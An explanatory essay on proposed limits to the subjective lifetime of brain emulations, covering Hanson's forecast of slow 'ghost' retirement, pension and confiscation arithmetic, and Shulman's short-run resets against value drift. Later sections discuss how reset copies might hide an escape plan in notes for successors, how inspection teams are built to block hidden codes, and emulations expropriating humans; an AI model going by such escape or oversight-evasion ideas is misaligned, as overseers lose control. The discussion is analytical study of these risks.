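# Limits on the subjective lifetime of brain emulations, and retirement to slow speeds

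## Emulations, subjective time and the kinds of limit proposed

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers write about them because a person in software would differ from other people in basic ways, including length of life. An emulation would have no body to wear out, and on fast enough hardware it could live through centuries while the people around it aged by months. Some writers expect that such minds would stop working, or slow down greatly, after a certain amount of experience, and others propose a rule requiring them to do so.

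"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of twenty years of progress in the field, reserves it for models that aim to match a brain's biological parts and the causal processes inside it. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), Schons explained that a large language model is in a sense a brain simulator, since it replicates some human behaviour, but it does so with a different architecture. For questions about lifespan, the behaviour must also remain human-like over time. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes this part of its definition, requiring the program to behave "truly as a human" even over long timescales.

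Making an emulation would require knowing both the state of a particular brain (which neurons connect to which, and how strongly) and the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions between them. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the wiring comes to about two petabytes, which could be stored as an ordinary, if large, file.

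An emulation's life is unusual because the emulation is a file plus rules for updating it. An operator can pause it by halting the updates, and it would notice only that the clock had jumped. The operator can also store a copy of the emulation at one moment, called a saved state, from which new copies can start. Each new copy wakes with the same memories and habits and then develops separately. In *The Age of Em*, the fullest account of a society of emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) estimates that they could afford to save themselves every five minutes of experience.

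### Subjective time

A subjective year is a year as the emulation experiences it, however much time passes outside. An emulation's speed is its subjective time divided by outside time. At speed 1,000, it lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, so it experiences a century in 36.5 days.

| Speed | Calendar time for a subjective century | Experience in one calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | 1,000 years |
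| 5 | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 100 years | 1 year |
| 1/1,000 | 100,000 years | about 9 hours |

Speed 1,000 is typical in Hanson's forecast, which assumes mature, specialised and cheap hardware. The first emulations would probably run far more slowly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a realistic model has to update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can begin the next. At speed 5, each step can take 20 microseconds, of which the neurons alone need about 11. At speed 10, the whole step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons. The memo estimates the price at around $40,000 an hour, or about $70 million per subjective year and $7 billion per subjective century at speed 5. Limits on subjective lifetime become a practical question only if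 costs fall by several orders of magnitude, because nobody would need a rule to stop people running emulations for centuries at that price.

Copying makes it less obvious how old an emulation is. Suppose a woman is scanned at 40, her emulation works for 60 subjective years, and the operator then makes a copy that works for another 10. The copy has existed for 10 subjective years, but its lineage age is 110, which counts all the subjective years behind its memories, including those before it was copied. If a limit counted only the years since the last copying, an operator could evade it by making a new copy every evening.

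A large amount of work also doesn't require an old mind. A thousand copies that each run for one year do a thousand years of work between them, and each is only a year older than the saved state it came from. They can divide a problem, but no single copy can spend decades building on what it has learned. How much a limit hinders the work therefore depends on how much of it a single emulation has to do.

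### Why anyone would want a limit

The body limits how long a person can work. An emulation's hardware will also fail, but the operator can load the latest saved state onto a new machine. The software has no natural end unless its makers decide to model biological ageing, so the owner, the emulation itself or a legislature has to choose how long it runs.

The choice matters most where other people have to trust the emulation, and the most common example is AI safety research. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue between Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and others, discusses a plan by the researcher known as davidad to produce human emulations before 2040. The plan's attraction was that one could "simply" run safety researchers faster instead of making them more productive. In the comments, one reader thought that a community of such researchers could work out how to align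 AI with human aims if it had a hundred years. Another guessed that after that time it would pick a plausible-sounding non-solution, with fatal results. Neither offered much argument, and both guesses leave open whether the researchers would still have their original goals after a century, and whether they could still give up a failing approach.

The first of these worries is value drift, a change over time in what a mind cares about, whether or not the mind approves of the change. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), an essay friendly to emulation, argues that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from. Even so, it predicts that without countermeasures the two would drift so far apart that the emulation would have to keep studying the original just to understand her goals.

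The definition of drift leaves out approval because people's approval of their own changed values is weak evidence that the change is harmless. People mostly endorse such changes, but a sceptic in the discussion of the essay *A world of competing human emulations* called this mostly a tautology, since the person endorsing the new values already holds them. A harder test is whether the earlier self would have agreed, which the sceptic thought accounted for perhaps a tenth of that endorsement. The fraction is a guess, but the test suits trusted work, because whoever handed over the responsibility was trusting the earlier self. Some drift would be moral progress, though an outsider may be unable to tell which part.

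Rigidity is a reduced ability to learn new tasks, drop old rules or adapt to changed conditions. It is a separate problem from value drift, and in one respect the opposite one. A rigid mind may keep its values and still be useless for research because it keeps applying methods that have stopped working. The two worries suggest very different limits. Hanson is concerned with rigidity and thinks in terms of a few subjective centuries. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) addresses drift and describes replacing copies in trusted posts with fresh ones after a short period of work. A limit short enough to prevent drift would also retire emulations before they became rigid, but one set only to prevent rigidity would leave generations for values to change.

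Subjective years may be the wrong measure for a limit. The memo on the AI transition expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would face. If the damage comes from isolation or strange surroundings, a decade in bad conditions could change a mind more than a century in good ones.

### What can happen at the limit

"Limit" can mean several things that differ greatly from the emulation's point of view. Suppose an engineer was scanned at 40 and the emulation has now worked for 100 subjective years. The operator still has the saved state from the day of the scan.

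Deletion erases the 140-year-old mind and a century of its memories, leaving only the saved state of the 40-year-old. People disagree about whether this is a death, and philosophers are divided on similar cases. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer leaned towards saying that the person dies. That case is easier than deletion at a limit, because the new body has all of the person's memories.

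The operator could instead store the emulation without running it. The 140-year-old would then experience nothing, but the file would preserve the emulation's full state, and someone could restart it later. Storage preserves only the possibility of further life, so its value depends on how reliable the promise is to keep the file and one day run it again.

Slow retirement keeps the emulation running at a much lower speed. At a thousandth of human speed, the engineer would have about nine hours of experience in each calendar year, and the outside world would seem to move very fast. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving the speed roughly halves the cost of computing, until memory becomes the main expense and further slowing saves little. Unlike a stored emulation, a slowed one can still form opinions, hold property and object to its treatment.

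The remaining possibility is to replace the emulation with a fresh copy of a saved state. The operator starts the 40-year-old again and gives that copy the job. Employers and overseers get back the values and flexibility they originally chose, but lose whatever the engineer learned in a hundred years, apart from what she wrote down. The operator must still delete, store or retire the old copy. In Shulman's version the old copy has consented to deletion beforehand, but an employer could instead combine replacement with a comfortable retirement at slow speed.

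Writers also differ in whether they forecast a limit or recommend one. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation and forecasts that old emulations would lose their jobs to younger ones, without any law requiring them to retire. A runtime cap is a recommendation for an enforced rule that an emulation may run at working speed for only a set number of subjective years. Different evidence counts against each. If minds stayed flexible for a thousand subjective years, Hanson's forecast would be wrong, but the case for a cap would be stronger, because markets would keep very old emulations in positions of trust. If minds became rigid after 80 subjective years, a cap at 200 would rarely apply.

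### How far brain emulation has come

Human brain emulation remains a distant goal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people in the world were working directly on it. No experiment had yet recorded nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain at once, spike by spike, according to the executive summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. Wiring maps are further along. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Hobbyists soon had the map "playing" video games, but Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", because the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strengths or delays. The Allen Institute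 reports estimates of three to eight years for a full emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. More capable AI could shorten that, though the memo on the AI transition still estimates at least about a year after AI reaches human level, because physical processes such as growing neurons and scanning tissue take time. Stanford's new "digital twin" of the human brain will be an AI model that learns from scans of roughly 100 people, not a reconstruction of any one of them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

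Most of today's brain models hold the strength of every synapse fixed, so they cannot learn, and they cannot be used to study how a mind becomes more rigid or otherwise changes over a long life. Davidad expected that the first human emulations, if made by any process he knew of, would probably be unable to form memories either. A runtime cap would do little for such an emulation, because it would in effect never get older. Later emulations that learned, but by slightly wrong rules, could pose a harder problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that the effect would resemble chronic drug exposure, leaving a recognisable person with altered learning, emotions and personality. This value drift would come from a faulty model rather than from age, and it might show within weeks.

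The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, and no one has observed a mind several centuries old, in software or otherwise. All evidence about older minds therefore comes from theory and from analogy with things people can study, such as ageing within an ordinary lifespan or artificial networks that keep learning for a long time.

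## Retirement as an economic outcome: Robin Hanson's analysis

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts that younger emulations would push older ones out of work. He assumes that markets are competitive, that emulations are cheap, and that nobody can yet redesign a mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. The limit on redesign matters for retirement because a firm that could restore an old worker's flexibility would have much less reason to replace her.

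### How a working life ends

A firm that needs another worker can copy one who already does the job well. Hanson expects this to push almost all wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, with most workers descending from the thousand or so people best suited to the available jobs. Because firms can copy any saved state of a person, they would choose one from the age at which that person is most productive. People today peak at about 40 to 50. According to The Age of Em's *Introduction*, most emulations would be near a peak age between 50 and a few centuries.

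The peak comes later partly because an emulation's body does not wear out, and partly because its world changes slowly relative to its own experience. Hanson assumes the economy would double about once a month. At speed 1,000, a career of 100 subjective years takes 36.5 days, during which the economy slightly more than doubles. Today's economy doubles every 15 years, so it grows about sixfold over a 40-year career. At speed 100, a century-long career would take a calendar year and span 12 doublings, and the job would probably change beyond recognition before the worker retired.

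Long careers must also have some advantage over starting a fresh copy for every task. A reader of a critical review on Econlib (2016) asked why anyone would leave an emulated chef running once it had produced the recipe. Hanson replied in the comments that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Experience therefore makes a worker more valuable for a while.

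In Hanson's view, experience eventually makes a worker less productive, because minds become inflexible as they adapt to particular conditions. His forecast depends on whether experience alone has this effect, which is a separate question. A worker could lose her job while still competent. Suppose a firm employs a 300-year-old accountant and still has her saved state from the age of 100. Both versions need the same hardware for each subjective hour. If the younger one gets more done in that hour, the firm will prefer her unless the older one accepts lower pay. But with wages close to the cost of hardware, the older one can't accept much less and still pay for the hardware she runs on.

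Hanson's chapter summaries say that emulations become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, but in an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he gave them a useful career of "perhaps a subjective century". For a person scanned at 40, that would mean retiring at about 140. Neither figure comes from measurements of very old minds, and retirement age probably varies a lot by job. Hanson suggests that a very fast programmer or small team might spend a whole subjective lifetime on a single software system. A younger copy would be more flexible but would not know the system, so the old programmer might keep her job much longer than the accountant.

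Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, lists three alternatives for a worker who can no longer support herself: erasure, slow running paid for by investments, and storage with occasional revivals to see what has happened. Hanson mostly discusses the first two. His talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), given four years before the book, presented slow retirement as a convenience for employers. Ending a worker might distress her, while running her at a thousandth of the speed would cost very little and let her see the future. He expected whole teams to retire together to keep their friendships.

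For a typical worker, who runs at 1,000 times human speed, a thousandth of working speed would be ordinary human speed. A retiree at a thousandth of human speed has slowed down by a factor of a million. The difference between the two speeds affects how much life she has left.

The Age of Em predicts that most emulations at any one time would be "spurs", copies that split off to do a task of a few hours and then end or retire to a far slower speed. Hanson thinks spurs would see ending as choosing not to remember the afternoon. Reason's reviewer doubted this because each spur would be a complete human mind with its own identity, and he saw "a huge potential source of conflict". He also noted that a spur with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a rebellion.

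### Why slow retirees are "ghosts"

Just before submitting the final draft of the book, Hanson added a passage comparing slow retirees to ghosts. Hanson's *The Ghosts Of Em* (2015) explains that people already talk about being "more alive", which they associate with energy, awareness and influence. Ghosts in stories have little of these. They cling to old haunts and old grievances, barely notice the living and rarely speak. Like ghosts, slow retirees would have inflexible minds, little money or status, and very slow responses. They might watch and judge the workers, who would see them only by switching to a special view of their virtual surroundings.

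If a worker running at 1,000 times human speed asked a question of a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed, she would wait almost 12 subjective days for each second of the answer. Even a retiree at human speed would take nearly three of the worker's subjective hours to say a ten-second sentence. Someone could pay to speed the retiree up for the conversation, but Hanson thinks workers would usually find it wiser to ignore these slow "ghosts", who would make poor allies.

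Retirees would also be closer to death in their own experience. If a war or collapse came in 30 days, a worker would experience more than 80 years before it, and a slow retiree about 43 minutes. For this reason, Hanson regards ghostliness as a matter of degree. An emulation whose career and investments went badly could keep cutting its speed to save money, becoming more ghostly each time, until slowing further saved almost nothing.

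### The cost of running slowly

That lowest sensible speed follows from a simple cost model. Let *a* be the cost of the computing needed to run an emulation at human speed for one calendar year, and let *m* be the cost of storing its mind for a year, which is the same at any speed. Then:

cost per calendar year = *a* × speed + *m*

The two terms are equal at a speed of *m*/*a*, the base speed. Running an emulation at ten times base speed costs 11*m* a year, and halving its speed saves 45%. At base speed it costs 2*m* a year, and halving the speed saves only 25%. Stopping it altogether would save only half, because storage would still cost *m* a year.

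To get a number for the book, Hanson combined hardware prices with estimates by Katja Grace of AI Impacts of how much memory and computing a brain uses. In 2015 this put the slowest speeds between one hundred-trillionth and one millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. The top of that range is a hundred million times the bottom. Applying the range to the future assumes that storage and computing will keep getting cheaper at similar rates, as they had for about four decades by Hanson's account. If computing got cheaper faster than storage, base speed would rise.

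At the middle estimate of speed, a mind would take about 317 calendar years to experience one second. Grace remarked that "immortality looks a lot like dying", and calculated that a mind running this slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Across the full range of speeds, she estimated between an hour and a thousand years of experience, but the correct figure at a millionth of human speed is nearly 14,000 years.

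The forecast of retirement does not depend on where base speed falls within the range. Even at the top of the range, storage would add only 0.1% to the cost of running at a thousandth of human speed. A worker who slowed from 1,000 times human speed to a thousandth of human speed would therefore cut her costs almost exactly a millionfold.

Whether a millionth of the cost is cheap depends on the starting price. The memo on the AI transition put the first emulations at about $70 million per subjective year. At that price, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about $70,000 per calendar year and experience less than nine hours in that time. Retirement becomes cheap in the mature industry that Hanson describes, where ordinary workers can pay for their own hardware.

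### An illustrative pension

Above base speed, a subjective hour costs about the same whether it takes a few seconds or a thousand hours of calendar time. Slowing down gives a retiree's savings more time to earn returns during each subjective hour, and Hanson expects very large returns. In his 2012 talk he said that if the economy doubled every week, an investment portfolio would too. The book uses a doubling time of a month.

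Suppose that a retiree's money doubles every month and that hardware prices stay the same. Doubling monthly is equivalent to continuous growth at about 69.3% a month (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). A fund worth 1/0.693, or about 1.44, months of running costs then earns one month's running costs every month. The retiree can live at human speed on the returns, without reducing the fund, for as long as the growth lasts.

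The fund is tiny compared with the cost of her career. The hardware for 100 subjective years of work costs as much as running her at human speed for 100 calendar years, or 1,200 months. The fund is 1.44/1,200 of that, or roughly 0.12%, which would cover about 44 subjective days of work. Retirement at a thousandth of human speed would need only a thousandth as much, equivalent to 63 minutes of work. Falling hardware prices would make both pensions even cheaper.

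For a spur that exists only to do a one-hour task, a fund worth 63 minutes of running costs would more than double the hardware bill. An employer who wanted to retire spurs instead of ending them would have to choose a speed closer to a millionth of the human rate, which would cost about as much as four seconds of work. This fits Hanson's expectation that spurs who don't end would retire to a "far slower" speed, but at a millionth of the human rate, they would experience a calendar year as half a minute.

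Monthly doubling is the most disputed number in the book. Hanson reached it in two ways. First, he estimated how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. A 3D printer that can make half its own parts in three days could copy itself in a week if the rest were as quick to make, or in five weeks if they took ten times longer. Second, he extrapolated from history, in which the doubling time fell from about 250,000 years for foragers to 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Hanson calls predictions of this second kind "fantastic" because they come from poorly understood patterns in a few data points.

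The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and the author of the Econlib review, thought both arguments were very weak. He pointed to zoning, scarce resources and the many tasks that might still need slow human workers, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have raised the same objection before farming or industry, and that a city or nation able to grow this fast would have a strong motive to remove the obstacles. Caplan answered in a rejoinder that faster growth constantly runs into new bottlenecks, so removing some of them is not enough, and he called odds of one in a million generous.

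Caplan's position is better supported, because a factory's ability to copy itself is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy can supply it with energy, land and materials. But slow retirement would be affordable even if he is right. Suppose the growth rate only doubled from today's, so that invested money took 7.5 years to double. A human-speed pension would then require almost 11 years of running costs, or about 11% of the hardware cost of the career, which is a serious expense for someone on near-subsistence wages. At a thousandth of human speed, the pension would cost only about four days' worth of work.

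Even if retirement is affordable, owners might not offer it. Another reader of the review asked why an owner would pay to run an emulation that was no longer productive. Caplan suggested that owners might motivate workers with threats of pain or death instead of promises of a comfortable retirement. Hanson replied that threats work mainly for routine physical labour, and that nobody gets the best work from today's most productive people by frightening them. Caplan objected that these people are free to quit, and cited the Soviet nuclear scientists who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. The dispute is as much about ownership as psychology, because a worker with her own savings can retire even if her employer sees no use in it, while an owned worker can retire only if the owner provides for it.

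### How long retirement would last

Fast economic growth makes the pension cheap, but it may also mean that the retiree experiences little life before the era ends. The Age of Em suggests that the era of emulations might last only a year or two by the calendar before something stranger replaces it. The economy doubled seven to ten times in each earlier era, and at one doubling a month that takes less than a year. A worker at speed 1,000 would experience one or two thousand years in one or two calendar years. The table continues the illustration above and assumes that the era lasts one calendar year after she retires.

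| Retirement speed | Pension fund, as working time it would pay for | Experience before the era ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human speed) | 44 days | 1 year |
| 1/1,000 | 63 minutes | under 9 hours |
| 1/1,000,000 | 4 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1/10,000,000,000 (middle estimate of base speed) | less than a millisecond | 3 milliseconds |

A retiree at a thousandth of human speed therefore has about nine hours of experience left before the era ends, after a career of a hundred years. Hanson calls slow retirement "an indefinite life", which is accurate only in the sense that no one has set an end date. He does not claim that everyone would die when the era ended. He told Klein that he does not know what would come next, but that retirees and biological humans would "care greatly" about it. If the next society kept the machines running and honoured the accounts, retirees would live beyond those nine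 hours.

Slower economic growth would probably make retirement both longer and more expensive. If an era lasts about ten economic doublings, and each takes 7.5 years, the retiree has 75 calendar years. At a thousandth of human speed, she would experience them as 27 days, which is better than nine hours but still very short compared with her career.

Storage might serve her better than slow running. Suppose she saves the equivalent of 63 minutes of work and, instead of living on the returns, is stored for a year while the money doubles 12 times. Ignoring the small cost of storage, she would wake with 4,096 times her savings, enough for about six months of experience at any speed she liked. Slow running would have given her less than nine hours but left the original fund intact. But she has to wake and spend the money before any collapse, whereas a slow retiree would already have had some of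 her retirement by then.

### Collapse and confiscation

Hanson says that a collapse or big revolution could kill both slow retirees and biological humans, and that the stability of the wider society would largely determine how long they lived. Confiscation is a separate danger because it could happen while the economy was doing well. Retirees would own property but do no work, so a retiree who lost her savings could no longer pay for her hardware.

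His defence starts with the observation that people today do not kill pensioners and take their money, although pensioners are mostly weaker than workers. This is partly because of social ties and partly because workers rely on the same laws and financial institutions that protect pensioners. In an earlier post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argued that robbing one group makes everyone else wonder who will be next, and that members of a well-integrated group would hear of the plan early and retaliate. *Prefer Law To Values*, from 2009, compares facing a future full of much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, and argues that what matters most is whether the residents respect property rights.

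A forum discussion of his ideas, *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, focused on the same point. One participant asked how investors would collect their astronomical compound returns if the emulations decided not to pay. Another replied that "non-retiree" is too shallow a category to hold a political or military coalition together. Grace at first doubted that law could restrain much more capable machines, but wrote in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that she had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Guive Assadi has since made a related argument in *The case for AI property rights*, that AI systems should be given property because owners have something to lose in a revolution.

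Caplan's objection is that small risks add up quickly when emulations live through so many years in a single calendar year. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%. He was writing about the safety of biological humans, but slow retirees would live on the same calendar and depend on the same institutions.

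The 40% figure requires about 100 generations in a calendar year, which at speed 1,000 would make each generation only ten subjective years long. With generations of 25 years the risk falls to 18%, and with century-long careers it falls to about 5%. Caplan assumed the 0.5% for the sake of argument, and the calculation treats each generation's choice as independent, although successive generations might be copies of the same few people. His general point still holds, because even at the 18% rate, a retiree at a thousandth of human speed would face that chance of losing everything in her first nine subjective hours of retirement.

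Hanson replied that he had been less reassuring than Caplan took him to be. He had offered "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth through the year or two of the era, and said he could promise little about what followed. Caplan answered that he had not asked for guarantees. Caplan's argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within about a year, and he wanted to know whether it was wrong, and if so why. Hanson's reply had not addressed Caplan's calculation.

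Emulated retirees are in some ways safer than the humans Caplan had in mind. Many workers would expect to become retirees soon, whereas Hanson concedes that they would never become biological humans. A worker with 50 subjective years left before retirement, running at speed 1,000, will retire in 18 days. Retirees would also have less worth stealing than humans with large fortunes and modest expenses. A retiree who spends all her returns keeps the same sum while the economy doubles every month, so after a year her share of the world's wealth is 1/4,096 of what it was.

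Retirees' slowness, however, weakens Hanson's argument that potential victims would hear of a plan and fight back. If workers at speed 1,000 spent a subjective year preparing to seize pension funds, a retiree at a thousandth of human speed would have about half a minute to notice. She would probably have little political power either. Hanson thinks that giving each emulation one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might work better. Under speed weighting, a million such retirees would have the same voting power as one worker. Retirees would therefore need someone at working speed to look after their interests, most naturally their clan, Hanson's term for all the copies of one original person. He expects clans to help their members and to be more trusted than families are now. It is harder to say whether a clan would stay loyal to a member who took weeks of its workers'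 subjective time to finish a sentence.

Caplan was more optimistic about this than his own calculation suggests. He thought employers would copy the most docile workaholics they could find, who would pose no serious threat to anyone. If so, retirees' savings might be fairly safe from the workers. But workers chosen for selfless service might also never ask for a pension, and their owners would then decide whether they retired.

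## Short runs as a safeguard against value drift

In Hanson's forecast, workers retire because younger copies get more done. In 2010, Carl Shulman proposed ending each run much earlier, while the worker was still at her best, to leave no time for value drift.

His paper is about superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Their willingness matters because the method involves deleting enormous numbers of copies, which would be much harder if they resisted.

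### Testing one mind and running it many times

Suppose a government wants police officers who won't take bribes. It starts copies from a promising candidate's saved state and puts them through psychological tests and staged situations, observing their software directly. Each fresh copy is offered a bribe for the first time, so testers can try a thousand versions of the offer on effectively the same person, whereas a human recruit would be suspicious after the first fake bribe.

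If the results are good, the government starts new copies from the tested state and sends them to work. After a short time it deletes each copy and starts another in its place. The candidate agrees to this before the operator saves her state, so every copy wakes up remembering that she agreed.

The argument assumes only that values usually take time to change, however that happens. After 30 years in the job, an ordinary officer may have little in common with the recruit who passed the tests. A copy of that recruit that runs for a day has at most a day in which to change.

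Short runs also make the tests more complete. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could keep an institution's goals stable for millions of years, points out that long situations take a lot of computation to simulate. Testers could run an emulation through a simulated day of police work thousands of times, but simulating a century of it even once would take as much computation as the career itself.

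However, resetting can't fix flaws the candidate already had, so every copy will share any that the tests missed. A shock or a persuasive argument might also change a copy's loyalties within an afternoon, although the next copy would start without that experience.

Having thousands of identical officers creates another weakness. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weak points, then use the same attack on all the others. A criminal who had stolen the officer's saved state could practise on it for as long as he liked. The officer he then approached would not know about his attempts on earlier copies unless someone had briefed her.

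Employers might adopt short runs even if they didn't care about loyalty. People work less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when they are asleep. Shulman suggests saving an emulation when it is most productive and starting a new copy from that state for each short task. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. As a rough illustration, if a person does eight hours of good work a day, copies that ran only through those hours would do three times as much work on the same hardware.

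### Police, inspectors and treaties

Copies of a single tested state could staff an entire police force, civil service or army. The government might even have one for each resident, which would allow it to regulate life in extraordinary detail. Shulman suggests it might use this power, for example, to prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction, control experiments on emulations and protect a liberal democratic constitution.

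Treaties are harder to enforce, because a country that lets foreign inspectors into its weapons laboratories also shows them how to attack those laboratories. Shulman proposes a joint team of copies from each side. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering and whose code anyone can examine. All the members see the same sensor feeds, and each can raise the alarm independently. They can send only short, public messages, which leave little room for hidden codes. To keep the inspectors loyal and protect the host country's secrets, the operators regularly return the whole team to its saved state. The inspectors then forget everything they saw, and only their reports remain.

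The later paper with Bostrom extends this to private computers. An inspector with full access could report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of everything else. The paper also considers "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently, and who should build them. If two rivals build one together, the more skilled side could hide a flaw that the other can't find. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let the other inspect the design, but only if the less skilled side can build a good enough bot. An inspection team of emulations would raise a similar problem, since each country would have to trust the other's saved states.

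### Why the same method could support tyranny

These methods do not require the officers' values to be good, and Shulman warns that a government could use them to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A soldier in an ordinary dictatorship may fire on a crowd, regret it and refuse the next order, but a regime that resets its emulated soldiers every evening erases their memory of the first crowd.

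Dictatorships also end because rulers die and new generations want something else. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* that digital people could remove both causes, because they need not age or be replaced by children. He imagines a virtual society programmed to reset whenever something important changes, such as who is in power. He finds this frightening, though he allows that locking in protections for human rights could be good. He thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive such technology, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside.

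Superorganisms might also be more dangerous in that competition. Shulman describes a first strike that would destroy the enemy but lead to retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism that deletes and replaces its members every day would lose only hardware, which the spoils of the war would pay to replace.

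Resetting also doesn't stop the people who give the orders from changing. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that the norms of whole cultures now drift faster than they did centuries ago, with less selection to correct them. A police force could keep the same values for a thousand years while the government that chose its saved state changed completely. The officers might then refuse to serve a tyrant, or they might keep enforcing rules that everyone else had good reason to abandon.

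### Passing work from one short life to the next

Scientists usually need to remember last month to do their job, while a police officer can do much of hers without it. In June 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a way to use resets in research. He proposed finding a scientist who is both brilliant and highly ethical, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and emulating him. The emulation would run at very high speed with the task of making the world safe, and would be reset to its original state after every subjective hour. Each version could leave information for the next, but only in a virtual book or library.

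The library lets the work continue beyond a single run, but every new copy has to read it. Suppose each copy adds notes that take two minutes to read. The second copy loses two minutes of its hour, the third loses four, and the 31st spends the whole hour reading. At speed 1,000, the project would reach that point in less than two minutes of outside time. Copies could delay this by condensing the notes or adding an index, but the scheme still works only for research whose results a newcomer can learn quickly from a summary. Much of what makes a scientist good, such as a sense of which approaches are likely to fail, is hard to write down.

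Participants in the discussion also pointed out that a copy that disliked being reset could hide an escape plan in its notes for its successors to complete. They added that a lone scientist would lack colleagues' criticism, though resetting a small community together might solve this. One participant suggested a subjective week instead of an hour, to leave enough time to write everything down, but still worried that the resets amounted to mass murder. When someone objected that nobody could know whether an hour was short enough, another participant replied that an hour at least leaves less room for moral drift than a thousand years.

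That answer supports shorter runs but doesn't establish how long they should be. In a 2025 online discussion of uploads, one participant could easily imagine becoming, after hundreds of years, someone they would find horrifying and no longer regard as themselves. The writer whose plan they were discussing felt protective towards the person he had been 10 or 15 years earlier. Both could be right, because a mind might stay recognisable for 15 years but not for 500. The same writer also described a use for a run of only 20 seconds, in which an emulation would predict that its original was about to regret a step in her reasoning and warn her in time.

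### What each length of cap gives up

A runtime cap could therefore be anything from a few seconds to several centuries. The cost of a short one depends mainly on how long the job takes to learn. If learning takes *L* years and the cap is *T* years, an emulation that starts untrained has *T* − *L* years left for useful work. Its productive share is:

(*T* − *L*) / *T*

With three years of training and a cap of ten years, the share is (10 − 3)/10, or 70%. If the cap is no longer than the training, the share is zero.

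| Runtime cap | Job learned in 1 month | Job learned in 3 years | Job learned in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | none | none | none |
| 1 year | 92% | none | none |
| 4 years | 98% | 25% | none |
| 10 years | 99% | 70% | none |
| 30 years | over 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 100 years | over 99% | 97% | 90% |

A one-hour cap allows only work that the emulation already knew how to do when the operator saved its state. A cap of a few years is enough for a guard or a clerk but very costly for a surgeon. A century is enough for almost any profession, but it is longer than any human career, so nobody knows how far the surgeon's values would drift.

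The gains from a longer cap also shrink quickly. A cap of ten times the training period gives a productive share of 90%. A cap of a hundred times the training period raises the share to only 99%, while giving values ten times as long to change. On these figures, concern for output is a good reason to allow several times the training period but a poor reason to allow centuries. However, the formula assumes that workers stop improving once they finish training. A short cap loses more output than the table shows if a researcher keeps improving for 50 years, and less if she becomes rigid.

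### Saving a new state after training

To solve the training problem, Shulman proposes saving a new state once an emulation has learned what it needs, and starting the working copies from that state. The operator then has to train only one emulation instead of every worker. Suppose one copy spends three years learning a job, and the operator then starts a thousand copies of the trained state that work for a month each. Together they do about 83 years of work for three years of training, so more than 96% of the total time is productive. If each copy had to learn the job itself, a one-month cap would make the job impossible.

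The trained state is three years older than the one the testers approved, so they have to test it again. One retest is manageable, but jobs change and training has to continue. Suppose the first state is 40 years old and the operator saves a new one after every three-year course, with each course starting from the last saved state. After 20 courses, the latest state has a lineage age of 100. No copy has run for more than three years, so a cap on the current run alone would not count the full 60 years of experience over which values could have drifted.

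Aging in stages is still safer than aging in one continuous run, because the operator can check each stage and keeps all the earlier states. Bostrom and Shulman propose letting earlier saved states observe the effects of a change in a mind and then approve or veto it. For example, the 40-year-old could question the 43-year-old before anyone made copies of her. But if each state judges only its immediate successor, 20 small changes could pass that the first state would have refused as a single large one. The original should therefore also take part in every review, even though she will understand the later work least.

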